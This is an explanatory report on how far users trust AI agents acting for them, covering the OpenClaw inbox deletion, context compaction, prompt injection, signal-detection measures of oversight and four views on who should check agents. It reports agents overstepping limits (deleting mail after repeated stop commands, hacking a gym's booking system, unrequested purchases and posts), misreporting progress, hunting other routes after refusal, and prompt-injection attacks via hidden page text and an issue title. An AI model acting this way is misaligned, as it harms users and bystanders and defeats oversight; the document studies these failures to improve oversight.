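# How far users trust the AI agents that act for them, and whether training or design can correct it

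## Delegated agents, how they fail, and what calibrated trust means

A delegated agent is an AI system that takes actions to carry out a task a user has given it. It sends the email, buys the ticket, deletes the files or runs the code, whereas an ordinary chatbot would only draft the message or explain the steps. Users must decide how much of the agent's work to check. That decision depends partly on whether they think the agent makes errors, might do more than they asked, or could be turned against them by a stranger. Users who trust the agent too much fail to stop harmful actions, while those who trust it too little lose the time it should have saved them.

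In February 2026 a specialist in AI safety misjudged this in public. Summer Yue is director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence laboratory, where alignment means getting AI systems to do what people intend. She had connected her email to OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on its user's own computer and, according to Krebs on Security (2026), is most useful with complete access to a person's digital life. She asked it to go through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". The programmer Simon Willison (2026) copied her posts of 23 February about what happened next and described her screenshots. The agent searched the inbox and ran commands to delete messages in bulk, one of them with a comment about trashing everything older than 15 February that was not on a keep list. Between 6:00 and 6:03 in the evening Yue asked what was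 going on, told it not to do that, and twice told it to stop, but it kept running commands. She could not halt it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini that hosted the agent and ended its processes.

Accounts differ on how many emails were lost. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* put the loss at hundreds, while Goldman (2026), in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, wrote of the entire inbox. Yue called it a "rookie mistake" and explained that weeks of good results on a small test inbox had made her overconfident. Her post drew close to 10 million views, according to Ahmed (2026), in *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’*, and within two weeks the researcher Kate Crawford asked, on the main stage of an industry fair in Barcelona, how anyone could delegate to such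 systems in a trusted way.

### How an agent works, and where the instruction went

A delegated agent consists of a language model, which takes in text and produces more text, and an ordinary program that runs the model in a loop. The program gives the model the user's request, any standing instructions and a list of tools. The model produces a plan and names a tool to call. The program runs that call, adds the result to the text and returns the full text to the model. This repeats until the model produces a final answer.

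A tool here is an operation that a service offers, such as reading an email, transferring money or deleting a file. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, notes that agents can discover tools while they run, and that no central authority verifies whether a tool's name and description cover everything the tool does. Users see only the final answer, sometimes an activity trace (the record of steps and stated reasons that an agent shows), and sometimes a permission prompt, which asks them to approve one action before the agent takes it.

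Because each round builds on the one before, small error rates add up. Shyamal Anadkat, a former OpenAI engineer, told Goldman that a system with 95% accuracy on single steps becomes chaotic over a 20-step job. If errors are independent and the agent never repairs one, the chance of getting all 20 steps right is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. Real agents repair some errors because they receive the result of each call, so this figure is pessimistic. Accumulating errors still explain why an agent that looks dependable on short tasks can disappoint on long ones.

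The weak point in Yue's case was memory. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, known as its context window. When a conversation nears that limit, the surrounding program usually compacts it, replacing the original with a summary written by a model. According to *Agents of Chaos* (2026), OpenClaw's memory consists of plain text files, and the model retains only what is in those files or in its current context. Shortly before compaction, the program prompts the agent once to save what should last. A rule that the user has only typed into the conversation therefore survives only if it gets into a file or the summary. Otherwise it is lost without warning. According to Yue, her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and the summary left out her instruction.

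Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, rebuilt the situation to test whether this could happen. They gave an agent a mailbox, tools to list, read and delete messages, and a rule not to act until told. Once the conversation passed 100,000 tokens (the word fragments in which models process text), the program compacted it. A scripted message then told the agent to carry on but did not authorise any deletion. The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of the 100 sessions, but deleted mail afterwards in 30 of them.

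The summary had kept the user's rule in only 25 of the 100 sessions. The agent made deletions in 28 of the 75 sessions without the rule (37%), compared with 2 of the 25 with it (8%). In the other 47 sessions that lost the rule, the agent happened to delete nothing. A user who tried the agent once and got one of those sessions would have concluded that the rule was still in force.

When the researchers had the user repeat the rule straight after compaction, deletions became less frequent but still occurred in 13 sessions out of 100. Yan likewise concludes from Yue's story that an instruction in plain language is not necessarily an enforced boundary, because the model weighs it along with other text.

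The experiment also shows why Yue could learn so little from weeks of success on a test inbox. In one setting that Wang and colleagues tried, compaction preserved around 90% of users' side rules in conversations of 10,000 tokens, and the share dropped as conversations grew longer. Across their main tests, the average at 100,000 tokens was 17%. Yue's test inbox may have been too small to trigger compaction, in which case this failure could not have occurred there. This does not prove that compaction caused her loss. Windows Central quotes a later post in which she wrote that she had removed every "be proactive" instruction she could find from the agent's files beforehand, but might have missed one and had not yet worked that part out.

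After the deletions the agent apologised, recorded the rule in its memory and told her, "It won't happen again." Only a line in a text file had changed. A user could easily read the message as a colleague's promise, but that would be anthropomorphism, the attribution of human qualities to a system. The drop from 30 sessions to 13 suggests that restating a rule helps, but the apology did not make the rule binding.

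### Mistakes, overreach and manipulation

A belief about agents can be right for one kind of failure and badly wrong for another, so the kinds need separate names.

A mistake is a wrong result that nobody caused on purpose. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* traces one to a variable collision, in which one name in a piece of code stands for two different things. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post about the company's coding agent, describes a more everyday kind of mistake, in which the agent treats a shared resource as a private test copy.

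Overreach is an action that the agent takes on its own and that goes beyond its task. A user asked an OpenClaw agent to book a gym class, and it reportedly hacked the gym's booking system and removed another person from the waiting list (Bonk, August 2026, *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system*). *Rogue AI agent tasked with booking a gym class hacks system*, from Tom's Hardware, adds that the aim was to move the user up. Most overreach is milder and looks like good service. In the simulated day that Yan built for an experiment, the assistant adds $12 of travel insurance that nobody requested, posts publicly that its user is travelling, and reads recent bank transactions to help with a trip budget. Anthropic's post describes a case from the company's incident log in which a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old lines of development in a code project.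 The agent listed the branches on the remote server, picked out those that matched a pattern and issued a command to delete them, though the user may have meant only the branches on the local machine.

Manipulation differs from both in that somebody wants the bad outcome. An outsider steers the agent, usually through text hidden in what it reads. Krebs on Security recounts an attack on Cline, an AI coding assistant whose makers had set up an automated agent to sort incoming problem reports. An attacker filed a report whose title looked like a note about performance but contained an instruction to install a software package. By exploiting this and several other weaknesses, the attacker got a malicious package into an official update, and thousands of computers ended up running OpenClaw without their owners' consent.

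Anthropic lists a fourth cause of dangerous actions, a misaligned model pursuing its own goal, and reported at the time that it did not see this in practice. To a user, such an action would look like overreach or a mistake, and the user could still only let it run or stop it.

Users need a different check to detect each of the three failures. They can find a mistake by comparing the result with the facts, such as whether the file, date or price is right. Overreach can pass that check. An insurance policy may be correctly priced and filled in even though nobody asked for it, so the user also has to compare the action with the original request. To detect manipulation, the user has to examine what the agent took in while working, which is the part of the process people delegate to avoid seeing. The deletion in Yue's inbox was both a mistake and overreach. It happened because a rule was lost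 in a summary, but it also went beyond what she had asked for, and carrying it out perfectly would not have changed that.

### Prompt injection and its missing signs

Attackers usually manipulate agents through prompt injection. They place text in a web page, email or file, and the agent treats it as an instruction. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) describes the general structure as having three parties: a user who issues a legitimate task, an agent that works on it, and an outside source that the agent consults. The attack succeeds when content from that source influences what the agent does, even though whoever wrote it has no authority to direct the agent.

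Models are open to this because many applications put the developer's instructions and material from strangers into one stretch of natural language, with no reliable mechanism to keep the two apart (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026, *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*). The model has to infer from wording and position which sentences carry authority, and it can get this wrong. The harm depends on what the agent can access. Krebs on Security reports Willison's rule of thumb that private data is open to theft wherever a system can access it, takes in untrusted content and can communicate with the outside. An email assistant that can send messages meets all three conditions by design.

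Planted instructions are already on the web, but they are rare. Khodayari and his co-authors searched about 1.2 billion addresses from a public web archive and confirmed injections on about 9,700 pages, or about eight per million. Their method started from known phrasings, so it would miss attacks worded in new ways. Site owners had planted thousands of the injections to keep their content out of AI training or to detect automated visitors, rather than to target users. In trials with 13 models, the highest rate of following the planted instructions was 8%, among smaller models that received the page as plain text.

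The same survey shows why a user rarely notices anything. With pages from other sources added, about 70% of the 15,300 confirmed instances were in parts of a page that browsers never display, such as comments and technical headers. Many of the rest used tiny type or text the same colour as its background. A user who opens the page to check therefore sees nothing unusual. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) points out that whether text is hidden depends on how the page is viewed. A different tool might expose the text, but the user would not necessarily understand or reject it. The agent's report may not help either. In the experiments in *Will the User Ever Know?* (2026), an agent could carry out a planted instruction, return to the user's task and give a final answer that showed no sign of the planted instruction.

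Willison distinguishes accidental damage by agents from prompt injection and worries more about injection. The distinction also matters for users because accidents are sometimes obvious, as Yue's was, and people can learn from them, while the victim of a successful injection may learn nothing from it.

### Mental model, trust and reliance

A mental model is a person's working idea of how a system behaves, which they use to predict what it will do. Sanchez, Yun and colleagues (2027), in *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, trace the term to cognitive psychology and complain that researchers now use it loosely and measure mental models in ways that are hard to compare, from interviews to drawings to prediction tests. In their example of a wrong model, a user believes that a coding agent cannot read the files that version-control software has been told to ignore. If the agent can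 read them, the user may unknowingly send confidential data to an outside company.

Trust is an attitude, the expectation that the agent will do what the user wants, while reliance is the behaviour of letting the agent act, or accepting its work, without checking. Overreliance is failing to check when a check was worth making.

Trust, reliance and the user's mental model of the agent can each change without the others. Yue's trust grew over weeks in which she learned nothing new about how the agent handled a long conversation. Someone else may read about compaction and be able to explain it to a friend, yet go on using the agent exactly as before. This is nominal awareness, the ability to state a risk without acting any differently because of it. Reliance can also grow without trust. Anthropic describes approval fatigue, in which people who face repeated permission prompts tire of them and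 stop paying close attention to what they approve, though they trust the agent no more than before. James Wilson, a security journalist quoted by Krebs on Security, is not comfortable running these agents without first isolating them, for instance on a separate network. A user who takes that precaution may rely heavily on an agent he does not trust at all, because he has limited the damage it can do.

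A questionnaire about trust therefore cannot replace a record of what people did. Participants in Yan's experiment rated their sense of control highly under all three permission systems tested, including one that let through more of the agent's overreach than the others. A record of approvals, in turn, does not reveal the attitude behind them. Studies that measure only one of the three do not show what happened to the other two.

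The idea of calibrated trust comes from research on older machines. In their 2004 review of trust in automation, John Lee and Katrina See described trust as calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. Overtrust exceeds the system's capabilities, and distrust falls short of them. They used the term resolution for how finely a person's trust follows differences in capability. In 1997, Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley had named two related behaviours: misuse, which is relying on automation when one should not, and disuse, which is neglecting automation that would have helped. Users of agents do both. Breeanna Whitehead, a consultant who builds AI systems for executives, told Goldman that most people either trust agents too much and clean up afterwards, or inspect every output and wonder where the saved time went.

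For agents, the goal is calibrated delegation, which means relying on the agent where it is dependable and checking or refusing where it is not. This requires the user to know where the agent is likely to fail. Suppose an agent gets 95 of every 100 actions right, and its user believes exactly that. Her belief is accurate on average but almost useless, because it does not help her pick out the other five. A long run of good actions may even make her less watchful for them, an effect that automation researchers call complacency.

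### Measuring whether a user can tell good actions from bad

Suppose a company trains its staff to watch their agents more closely, and afterwards they stop twice as many bad actions. The training may have taught them to recognise bad actions, or just to stop more actions of every kind. To tell which, the company would also need to compare how many good actions they stopped before and after the training.

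Signal detection theory, which psychologists took over from radar engineering in the 1950s, supplies a measure that uses both counts. It is called d′ ("d-prime"):

d′ = z(share of bad actions stopped) − z(share of good actions stopped)

The function z turns a share into a position on the standard normal curve. A share of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about +1 and 16% about −1. A user who stops the same share of bad actions as good ones has a d′ of 0, however many she stops, and d′ grows as the two shares move apart. It measures discrimination, the user's ability to tell the agent's bad actions from its good ones.

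In an invented example, a user stops 20 of 100 bad actions and 5 of 100 good ones before training. The z-values are −0.84 and −1.64, so d′ is about 0.80. After training, she stops 40 bad actions and 16 good ones. The z-values are now −0.25 and −0.99, so d′ is about 0.74. The table adds two comparisons.

| | Bad actions stopped, of 100 | Good actions stopped, of 100 | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20 | 5 | 0.80 |
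| After training | 40 | 16 | 0.74 |
| Same discrimination as before, more suspicion | 40 | 14.5 | 0.80 |
| Better discrimination, same share of good actions stopped | 40 | 5 | 1.39 |

The trained user catches twice as many bad actions, but her results are almost exactly what they would have been if she had only become more suspicious. With 100 actions of each kind, the gap between 0.80 and 0.74 is well within chance, so there is no reason to think the training made her worse. This outcome is called indiscriminate caution, which means refusing or checking more of everything without getting better at telling bad actions from good ones.

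The downside of the training depends on how rare bad actions are. If 10 of every 1,000 actions are bad, she catches four of them after the training, up from two. But she also wrongly stops about 158 good actions, up from about 50, which few people would keep up for long.

One of the two counts can also get worse while the other improves. Anthropic has published figures that show this for a two-stage automatic reviewer, which can check its coding agent's proposed actions in the user's place. The fast first stage alone stopped 93.4% of a set of real overeager actions and 8.5% of ordinary ones. With a slower second stage added, the reviewer stopped only 83% of the overeager actions, but also only 0.4% of the ordinary ones. By the formula above, d′ rose from about 2.9 to about 3.6, though these values are rough because the set had only 52 overeager actions. Judged by catch rate alone, the two-stage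 reviewer would have looked worse, even though it was better at telling the two kinds of action apart. Yan reports the share of overreach blocked alongside the share of required actions completed because a system can block more overreach simply by blocking more required actions too.

To measure discrimination, a study therefore has to show participants both good and bad actions. If every item is an attack, the most suspicious participant gets the top score, as would a rule that refuses everything.

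### When a check is worth making

Even a user with excellent discrimination should let some actions through unexamined, because looking takes time. A check is worth making when

chance of failure × loss × chance the check catches it > cost of the check

If an agent's action fails once in 1,000 times and each failure costs the user $2,000, the expected loss is $2.00 per action. Suppose checking the action takes $0.50 worth of her time. A check that catches 15% of failures saves $0.30 on average, leaving her $0.20 worse off, while one that catches 90% saves $1.80, leaving her $1.30 better off. With the agent, stakes and effort unchanged, checking is worthwhile only if it catches more than 25% of failures.

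The left side of the condition overstates the benefit of checking because it leaves out the good actions that a nervous checker stops by mistake. A fuller version would add the harm from stopping them to the right side, which would count against indiscriminate caution. The loss term also shrinks when the user can reverse the action, so moving a message to a recoverable trash folder deserves less scrutiny than making a payment or posting publicly.

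The condition changes what counts as evidence of misplaced trust. A user who approves a prompt without reading it may overestimate the agent, or she may have judged correctly that a glance at a line of technical text would tell her nothing. In the second case, more warnings about the agent's fallibility give her no reason to behave differently, but a prompt that let her catch 90% of failures would. The size of the loss matters as much. If the same action could cost her $20,000, even a check that catches 15% of failures saves $3.00 for every $0.50 she spends, and skipping it is overreliance whatever her reasons.

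## Four views on users' trust and on who should check the agent

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). At least four explanations fit this figure. Users may misunderstand how agents fail, and so see nothing to worry about. The prompts may leave out what users need to judge an action. The number of prompts may have worn users down. Or users may have sensibly concluded that most prompts are not worth reading. The figure would also fit careful users whose agents rarely proposed anything harmful.

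Each explanation calls for a different remedy. If users misunderstand agents, someone should teach them. If the prompts are uninformative, designers should change them. If people cannot keep up with an agent, software should do most of the checking. If skipping a check is often sensible, checking should take less time and effort.

### The mental-model view: delegation puts people in a cooperative frame of mind

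*Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) argues that handing a task to an agent changes the question a person has in mind. Someone who receives an unexpected email acts as a gatekeeper and asks whether it is safe, but once she has told an agent to sort her inbox, she acts as a manager and asks whether the job is done. She chose the agent and wants it to succeed, so she doesn't read its report as she would a message from a stranger.

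The change matters most for manipulation. A phishing attacker has to trick the victim directly, with a fraudulent message, into giving away passwords or money, whereas in a prompt injection the attacker deceives the agent. The user then receives the result as part of work she asked for, so it does not trigger her usual suspicion of outsiders. Li and colleagues list three things that users take for granted: that the agent works from genuine information, that it remembers the task accurately, and that its tools do what they are supposed to do. If Summer Yue is right that her instruction dropped out of a summary, her lost emails show how the assumption about memory can fail.

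They therefore argue that users should be trained through experience. Agents work in open environments where no technical safeguard is fully reliable, so the user is often the last line of defence. Users fail in that role mostly because their mental model is wrong, rather than because they are careless. Telling them to be careful achieves little, since a person who expects cooperation does not notice when the advice applies. Experience might change that expectation. Li and colleagues propose a "security flight simulator", in which people do realistic work with a compromised agent, usually miss the attack, and then find out what happened. The platform they built for their own study, in which few participants noticed the attacks, is a first version of this simulator.

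The least certain part of this argument is that correcting users' understanding of the agent will lead them to check it better. A user who has learned that web pages can carry hidden instructions still cannot see them in the agent's summary, and may only become warier of everything. Li and colleagues support the simulator mainly with participants' statements that they would be more cautious in future, but people with only nominal awareness would say the same.

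### The interface view: users cannot judge what they cannot see

For *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, Shome, Krishnan and Das (2025) watched newcomers try two commercial agents, and they blame the products. They argue that agents require trust before users have any grounds for it. A chat box gives little idea of what the agent can do. The agent may need a user's account before it has produced anything for her, and may start planning her trip without asking what kind of room she wants. Its log scrolls too quickly to follow and uses terms such as "clicking element" that mean little to a layperson. When it fails, it may freeze without an error message. Even a user who understands AI agents well in general could therefore have no basis for trusting or distrusting a particular agent on a particular task.

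Their main remedy is a plan that the user and agent agree on before work begins. It would list the steps, the tools, what the user must do herself and what the first intermediate result will look like. She could change the plan before approving it, and pause or correct the agent while it runs. They also want agents to recognise when they are stuck, and displays to show the main milestones first, with details available to users who want them.

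Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, make a similar case about permission prompts, drawing on interviews and a survey of software practitioners. A prompt usually asks whether the agent may perform an operation, but users also care whether the operation fits the task and whether they could undo it. An agent can stay within its permissions and still do far more than its user wanted, so Salerno and colleagues would keep what an agent may do separate from what the user intended. They would have prompts show whether an action is reversible and how to recover from it, and ask for extra confirmation when recovery is difficult.

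They also point out that a refusal is ambiguous. A user who will not let the agent open her password file may object only to opening that file, or to anything that requires the password. The difference matters because agents look for another route when refused, and current prompts give her no way to say which she means. An approval can be just as unclear. Someone who clicks "allow" forty times may be tired or facing a deadline, and Salerno and colleagues warn toolmakers not to treat those clicks as a lasting preference.

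On this view, ordinary people could judge well if they were shown a few well-chosen facts when they had to decide. They would not need more information overall. Salerno and colleagues say that greater transparency does not always make oversight easier, because people give up on long records.

Li and colleagues found that some users took security warnings as a sign of a well-made system and trusted it more, so a display can change people's trust without improving their judgement. Some facts are also harder to display than others. A prompt can easily show that a deletion is permanent, but it is much harder to show that the agent's reason for deleting came from an attacker, because a program that could reliably identify the attacker's text could have blocked it.

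### The automation view: people cannot keep up routine checking

Anthropic argues that permission prompts require developers to make dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day, often in the middle of other work, and that reviewing at that rate becomes a habit. Neither better training nor clearer wording would reduce the number of prompts. Software does not tire, and Anthropic cites its own test, in which an automatic reviewer stopped far more dangerous commands than human testers did.

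People seem to engage when decisions are larger and rarer. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, but only 3% of individual permission requests. On this view, software should therefore review routine actions, and people should keep the few decisions that matter most.

In August 2026, Anthropic made automatic review the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. In October it announced the same for most of its apps. A classifier, a model that sorts actions into permitted and blocked, checks each tool call for actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. When it blocks one, the agent tries another way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the program goes back to asking for approval. Anthropic designed the classifier never to approve certain actions, such as sending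 a user's code or secrets to an outside destination. The company still advises people to review for themselves any high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems that customers depend on.

Anthropic is defending its own product here, and it benefits when agents run for longer without interruption. The case for a division of labour is also weaker than the case that people get tired. A 3% rejection rate would be about right if 97% of requests were harmless, and Anthropic accepts that most of them probably are. The 39% shows that people respond to plans, but not that they would notice a dangerous step in one, because a developer may reject a plan simply because she dislikes its design. Nobody can calculate d′ from either figure, since neither separates good proposals from bad ones.

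The classifier also has to work out what the user wanted from a request that may be vague, such as "Clean up old branches", which is no clearer to the classifier than to the agent.

### The cost-benefit view: Herley's argument

The classic statement of the fourth view is older than any of these agents. In *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, Herley (2009), a researcher at Microsoft, argued that people ignored advice about passwords, fraudulent websites and browser warnings because following it took more effort than the benefit justified. The usual explanations had been that users were lazy or did not understand the danger.

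His starting point is that attacks and advice spread their costs differently. An attack harms a small share of people, usually once, while advice demands effort from everybody, every day. Suppose a fraction p of users suffers a harm H from some attack each year, and a piece of advice lowers that fraction by Δp. The average user then gains Δp × H a year from following it. Experts tend to recommend anything that lowers the risk at all, but Herley sets a stricter test:

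cost of following the advice < Δp × H

A check on an agent is worth making under the same condition, where Δp combines the chance of a failure and the chance that the check catches it.

Much of the advice on phishing fails the test badly. Herley used an estimate that 0.37% of users fell victim each year, and supposed that each spent ten hours clearing up. That averages 2.2 minutes per user per year. Someone who spent one minute a day examining web addresses would use 365 minutes a year, about 164 times what phishing itself cost the average person. Advice that ended phishing altogether would be worth following only if it took less than 0.36 seconds a day. (Herley applies this limit to advice that halves the risk, but by his own formula the limit in that case is 0.18 seconds.)

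The financial case is no better. He estimated American phishing losses at $60 million a year, or 33 cents for each of 180 million adults online, less than three minutes' pay at the minimum wage. Banks appeared to cover nearly all of these losses, and federal rules limited customers' liability to $50 if they reported the loss within two days.

Herley thinks experts miss this because they describe the worst case, while users respond to the average. When 0.37% of people fall victim, the worst case is about 270 times as bad as the average. Advice also piles up. One government list had 51 tips, each leading to at least a page of text, and people with no effort to spare can follow a new tip only by dropping an old one. Herley wants experts to find out how often attacks succeed, retire outdated advice and rank what remains, but he does not encourage anyone to ignore security policies.

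The argument also applies to agents. A developer who sees 100 prompts a day and could read each one properly in five seconds would spend about 35 hours reading them over 250 working days. If reading lets her stop 15% of the harmful actions, it saves her time overall only if those actions would otherwise take up more than 230 hours of her year. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) makes a similar argument about people who review code written by agents: when the consequences of a missed defect feel remote, a shallow review is the rational response even for someone who means to be careful. It proposes making verification take less effort than uncritical acceptance.

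Experimental evidence supports the idea that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefit. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos et al. (2022) gave participants an AI system's predictions and explanations they could use to check them. Participants overrelied more when the explanations were hard to understand, and less when a bonus raised the value of a right answer. They conclude that overreliance is at least partly "a strategic choice". If so, the automation view is too pessimistic in treating poor checking as a fixed limit.

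### Use without trust: a study of 51 daily users

In a newer version of the cost-benefit view, trust does not explain why people use AI at all. For *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied 51 daily chatbot users and people around them (18 in New York, 19 in Singapore and 14 in Berlin). Between April and July 2025, the main participants recorded video diaries of notable experiences and gave interviews of about two hours in their homes and offices, and twelve of them gave a second interview.

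The researchers observed users who did not fit older theories of trust in automation, which assume that people need a system to be reliable before they will use it, and that trust grows with good performance and falls after failures. One business owner asked a chatbot for an investor presentation. It repeatedly told her that the work was nearly finished, then failed ten hours before the meeting, and she had to make the slides herself. She kept using it because she credited chatbots with helping her recognise spiritual abuse and leave a religious cult, and this failure did not outweigh that. A medical student who discovered that a chatbot had invented a key figure in its investment advice said, "Trust can't be broken because I never had it in the first place."

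Beacock and colleagues conclude that such users are weighing gains in agency, the capacity to act and shape one's own life, against the harm an error might do. On this account, people judge how the tool makes them feel about their own abilities more than they judge the tool itself. An error, or a lecture about errors, may therefore lower someone's trust without changing her use of the tool.

The study is good evidence that people can rely on something they say they do not trust, but much weaker evidence about delegated agents. Google funded it, and the sample was small and deliberately drawn from early adopters, though most of them were sceptical about what AI would do to society. Most participants were using chatbots, whose wrong answers they could still discard, whereas an agent has already acted by the time the user sees its mistake. The researchers also report more about why people kept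 using the tool than about what they checked, so the business owner could have stayed loyal to her chatbot and still inspected every slide.

Beacock and colleagues observed that participants with unstable lives, who had fewer people or services to fall back on, used chatbots across more sensitive matters and reported the largest gains. This should worry anyone reassured by this weighing of gains and costs, because these participants might also have been the least able to recover from a serious error. Beacock and colleagues also caution that some of the gains may be illusory.

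### Where Herley's argument fails

Herley claims that security advice costs the average user more than it saves, and that users reject it because they have sensed this. For the second claim to hold, users must have some idea of how likely a loss is and how large it would be. Herley admits that nobody knew how many accounts were lost because of weak or reused passwords. Yet he believes that users understand the real risks better than experts do, because so many ignore the advice without apparent harm.

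People can learn a risk in this way only if losses are visible and fairly common. Phishing nearly met these conditions, since a theft shows up on a bank statement and roughly one user in 270 fell victim each year. The law also limited the damage. A manipulated agent may give its user no sign that anything went wrong, and a refund can't undo the leak of a file. The risk also changes whenever the maker updates the model or the user connects another account.

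Suppose an agent has carried out 1,000 actions for a user without any trouble. She had about a 90% chance of seeing that clean record if one action in 10,000 leads to a loss of $20,000, and a 99.9% chance if only one in a million does. Her experience hardly helps her tell the two rates apart, but the expected loss is $2.00 per action at the higher rate and $0.02 at the lower. A check that costs $0.50 and catches 90% of failures is well worth making at the higher rate but not at the lower. Without knowing the rate, she can only guess whether to check. Her guess may be right, and the example doesn't show that people underestimate the risk, but guessing is not the informed rejection that Herley describes.

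Users who skip checks also lose the chance to learn whether those checks were needed. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) describes a simulation in which people either solve a task alone, accept an AI's answer unchecked or spend extra effort verifying it. People who verify the answer learn how good it was, while those who accept it unchecked learn less and form too favourable a view of it. This is an assumption of the model, not a finding, but it plausibly explains how someone could keep believing that checks are unnecessary.

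Even people who know the odds weigh risk against effort imperfectly. Redmiles, Mazurek and Dickerson (2018), in *Dancing Pigs or Externalities?*, invited 150 online workers to use a simulated bank account holding up to $5 of real money. They told each person the chance that a simulated hacker would empty the account, which was 1%, 20% or 50%, and how much protection a second login step would give. They then compared the value of that protection with the time it took, and found that only about half of the choices were the best ones financially. People chose better when the risk was higher, but they tended to stick with their first decision. The result supports a modest version of Herley's view, in which people respond to effort and risk without calculating them well. However, the stakes were small, and the participants knew their odds, which users of agents do not.

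Herley's test also applies differently when someone else bears the loss. Banks that repaid their customers had good reason to hunt for fraud themselves. A user who skips a check on her agent may save herself time while the loss falls on her employer, or on the stranger who loses a place on a gym's waiting list.

His reasoning holds up best for an agent's routine work, such as drafts and edits to files with backups, where errors are easy to see and reverse. It is weakest for manipulation. It is still fair to apply his test to the other three views and require that any course, prompt or reviewer spare users more trouble than it causes them.

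### What the four views share, and what divides them

Holders of all four views accept that people often let agents' work through without a real check, and that this is sometimes a mistake. None expects general warnings to help much. Li and colleagues think that telling people to "be careful" fails when they are in a cooperative frame of mind, and Herley thinks that exaggerating dangers teaches people to stop listening. All four sides also agree that attention is limited. Even Li and colleagues, who want warnings to interrupt people, insist that the check that follows be easy. None claims that software can remove the risk entirely.

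They disagree about matters of fact, which experiments and usage records can help to settle.

| Question | What the answers would favour |
|---|---|
| With the same interface and stakes, do people who understand how agents fail catch more bad actions? | If they do, the mental-model view gains. If they only describe the risks better, the remedy lies elsewhere. |
| Does practice with simulated failures raise d′, and does the gain last? | A lasting rise favours the mental-model view. If people merely stop more of everything, the training has produced indiscriminate caution. |
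| Does a better display raise d′ for the same people and the same agent? | A rise favours the interface view. A change in trust alone counts against it. |
| Does checking decline with repetition even when prompts are clear and stakes are high? | If so, the automation view gains. If clear prompts prevent the decline, the interface view does; if high stakes prevent it, the cost-benefit view does. |
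| Can an automatic reviewer tell bad actions from good ones better than people can, including overreach? | If it can, the automation view gains. If it fails where the answer depends on what the user meant, people must keep more of the work. |
| Do people judge plans better than single actions? | If they do, both the automation view and the interface view gain. If not, the largest decisions have no dependable checker. |
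| Do people check more when checks are cheap or losses large, and do they know roughly how large the losses are? | Yes to both favours the cost-benefit view. If they respond to costs but misjudge losses, part of the problem is a wrong mental model. |

The answers may depend on the kind of failure. A user knows what she asked for, so a clear prompt might be enough for her to recognise overreach. She doesn't know about text hidden in a web page, so an automatic reviewer that reads the page may do better than any amount of training. She may be right not to check for ordinary mistakes that she can correct in seconds, such as a wrong date in a calendar entry.

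## What do users believe about mistakes, overreach and manipulation?

Users of AI agents commonly expect them to make mistakes, and many software developers also watch for agents that do more than they asked. There is far less evidence on whether users know that a stranger can manipulate an agent, or suspect that it may favour the company that made it. This gap matters if poor checking is blamed on false beliefs, because training can correct a false belief only if users hold it.

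### Mistakes: common doubts and unnoticed errors

The most detailed evidence on people who use agents at work comes from Salerno and colleagues, who interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026. Of these, 14 used AI assistants daily. The researchers then built a survey from the interviews and analysed 115 responses. 73.0% of respondents said they fully understood how their agents behaved, 24.3% said they partly understood, and 0.9% said they did not understand at all. Yet almost half of the interviewees described their understanding as partial or absent.

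Part of the difference probably comes from the format. Survey respondents only tick a box, but interviewees have to explain themselves and may notice, while talking, how little they can explain. One interviewee said, "I only understand the output of what it's giving me". Others were unsure how tools such as Claude Code decided when to ask for permission, or what happened to their data. Salerno and colleagues add that people usually overestimate their own understanding.

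Of the same 115 respondents, 62.6% (72 people) doubted agents' claims about what they were doing. Since 73.0% (84 people) claimed full understanding, at least 41 people must have reported both. A developer may understand her agent well enough to doubt its reports, so the 73.0% is not a measure of trust. Most respondents said they acted on their doubts: 73.9% reviewed the agent's changes by hand, 67.0% checked its logs or stated reasoning, and 39.1% used another tool or agent to check the work.

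How carefully users say they handle permission prompts depends on the question. Among the 107 respondents who answered this part of the survey, 70.1% said they paid close attention to permissions, but only 47.7% said they read requests carefully. In overlapping answers, 33.6% said they skimmed requests, 31.8% checked the file named in the request, 25.2% concentrated on the command or title, and 20.6% approved by default. A third also said they had become less careful over time, which Salerno and colleagues think is an underestimate. These self-reports are hard to reconcile with the 97% approval rate in Claude Code, unless most of those prompts were harmless.

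Respondents said they paid more attention when the risk was higher. Most (76.6%) said they looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% said the same of unexpected requests. If they behave this way in practice, their delegation is close to calibrated, at least for the risks that a prompt shows.

The 31 people whom Shome and colleagues observed had never used an agent before, and they had a less useful idea of how agents fail. Each attempted two of three tasks (planning a holiday, making slides, and budgeting $2,000 for personal development) for 20 minutes each, using OpenAI's Operator or a competing agent, Manus. Participants worried about false information, much as they might with a chatbot. One wondered how a company could make money by renting out a car for $10 a day, and another noticed that Manus had recommended courses that did not exist.

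They were much worse at recognising that an action had failed. Fourteen of the 31 encountered at least one operational error, such as Operator freezing when it could not connect to a slide-making website. Many did not notice the errors. Others decided that the website was incompatible, that their own computer's security settings were interfering, or that they had done something wrong. They kept rewording their requests until the interviewer stepped in. One man said, "I didn't realize it was failing", and blamed his own ignorance of the platform.

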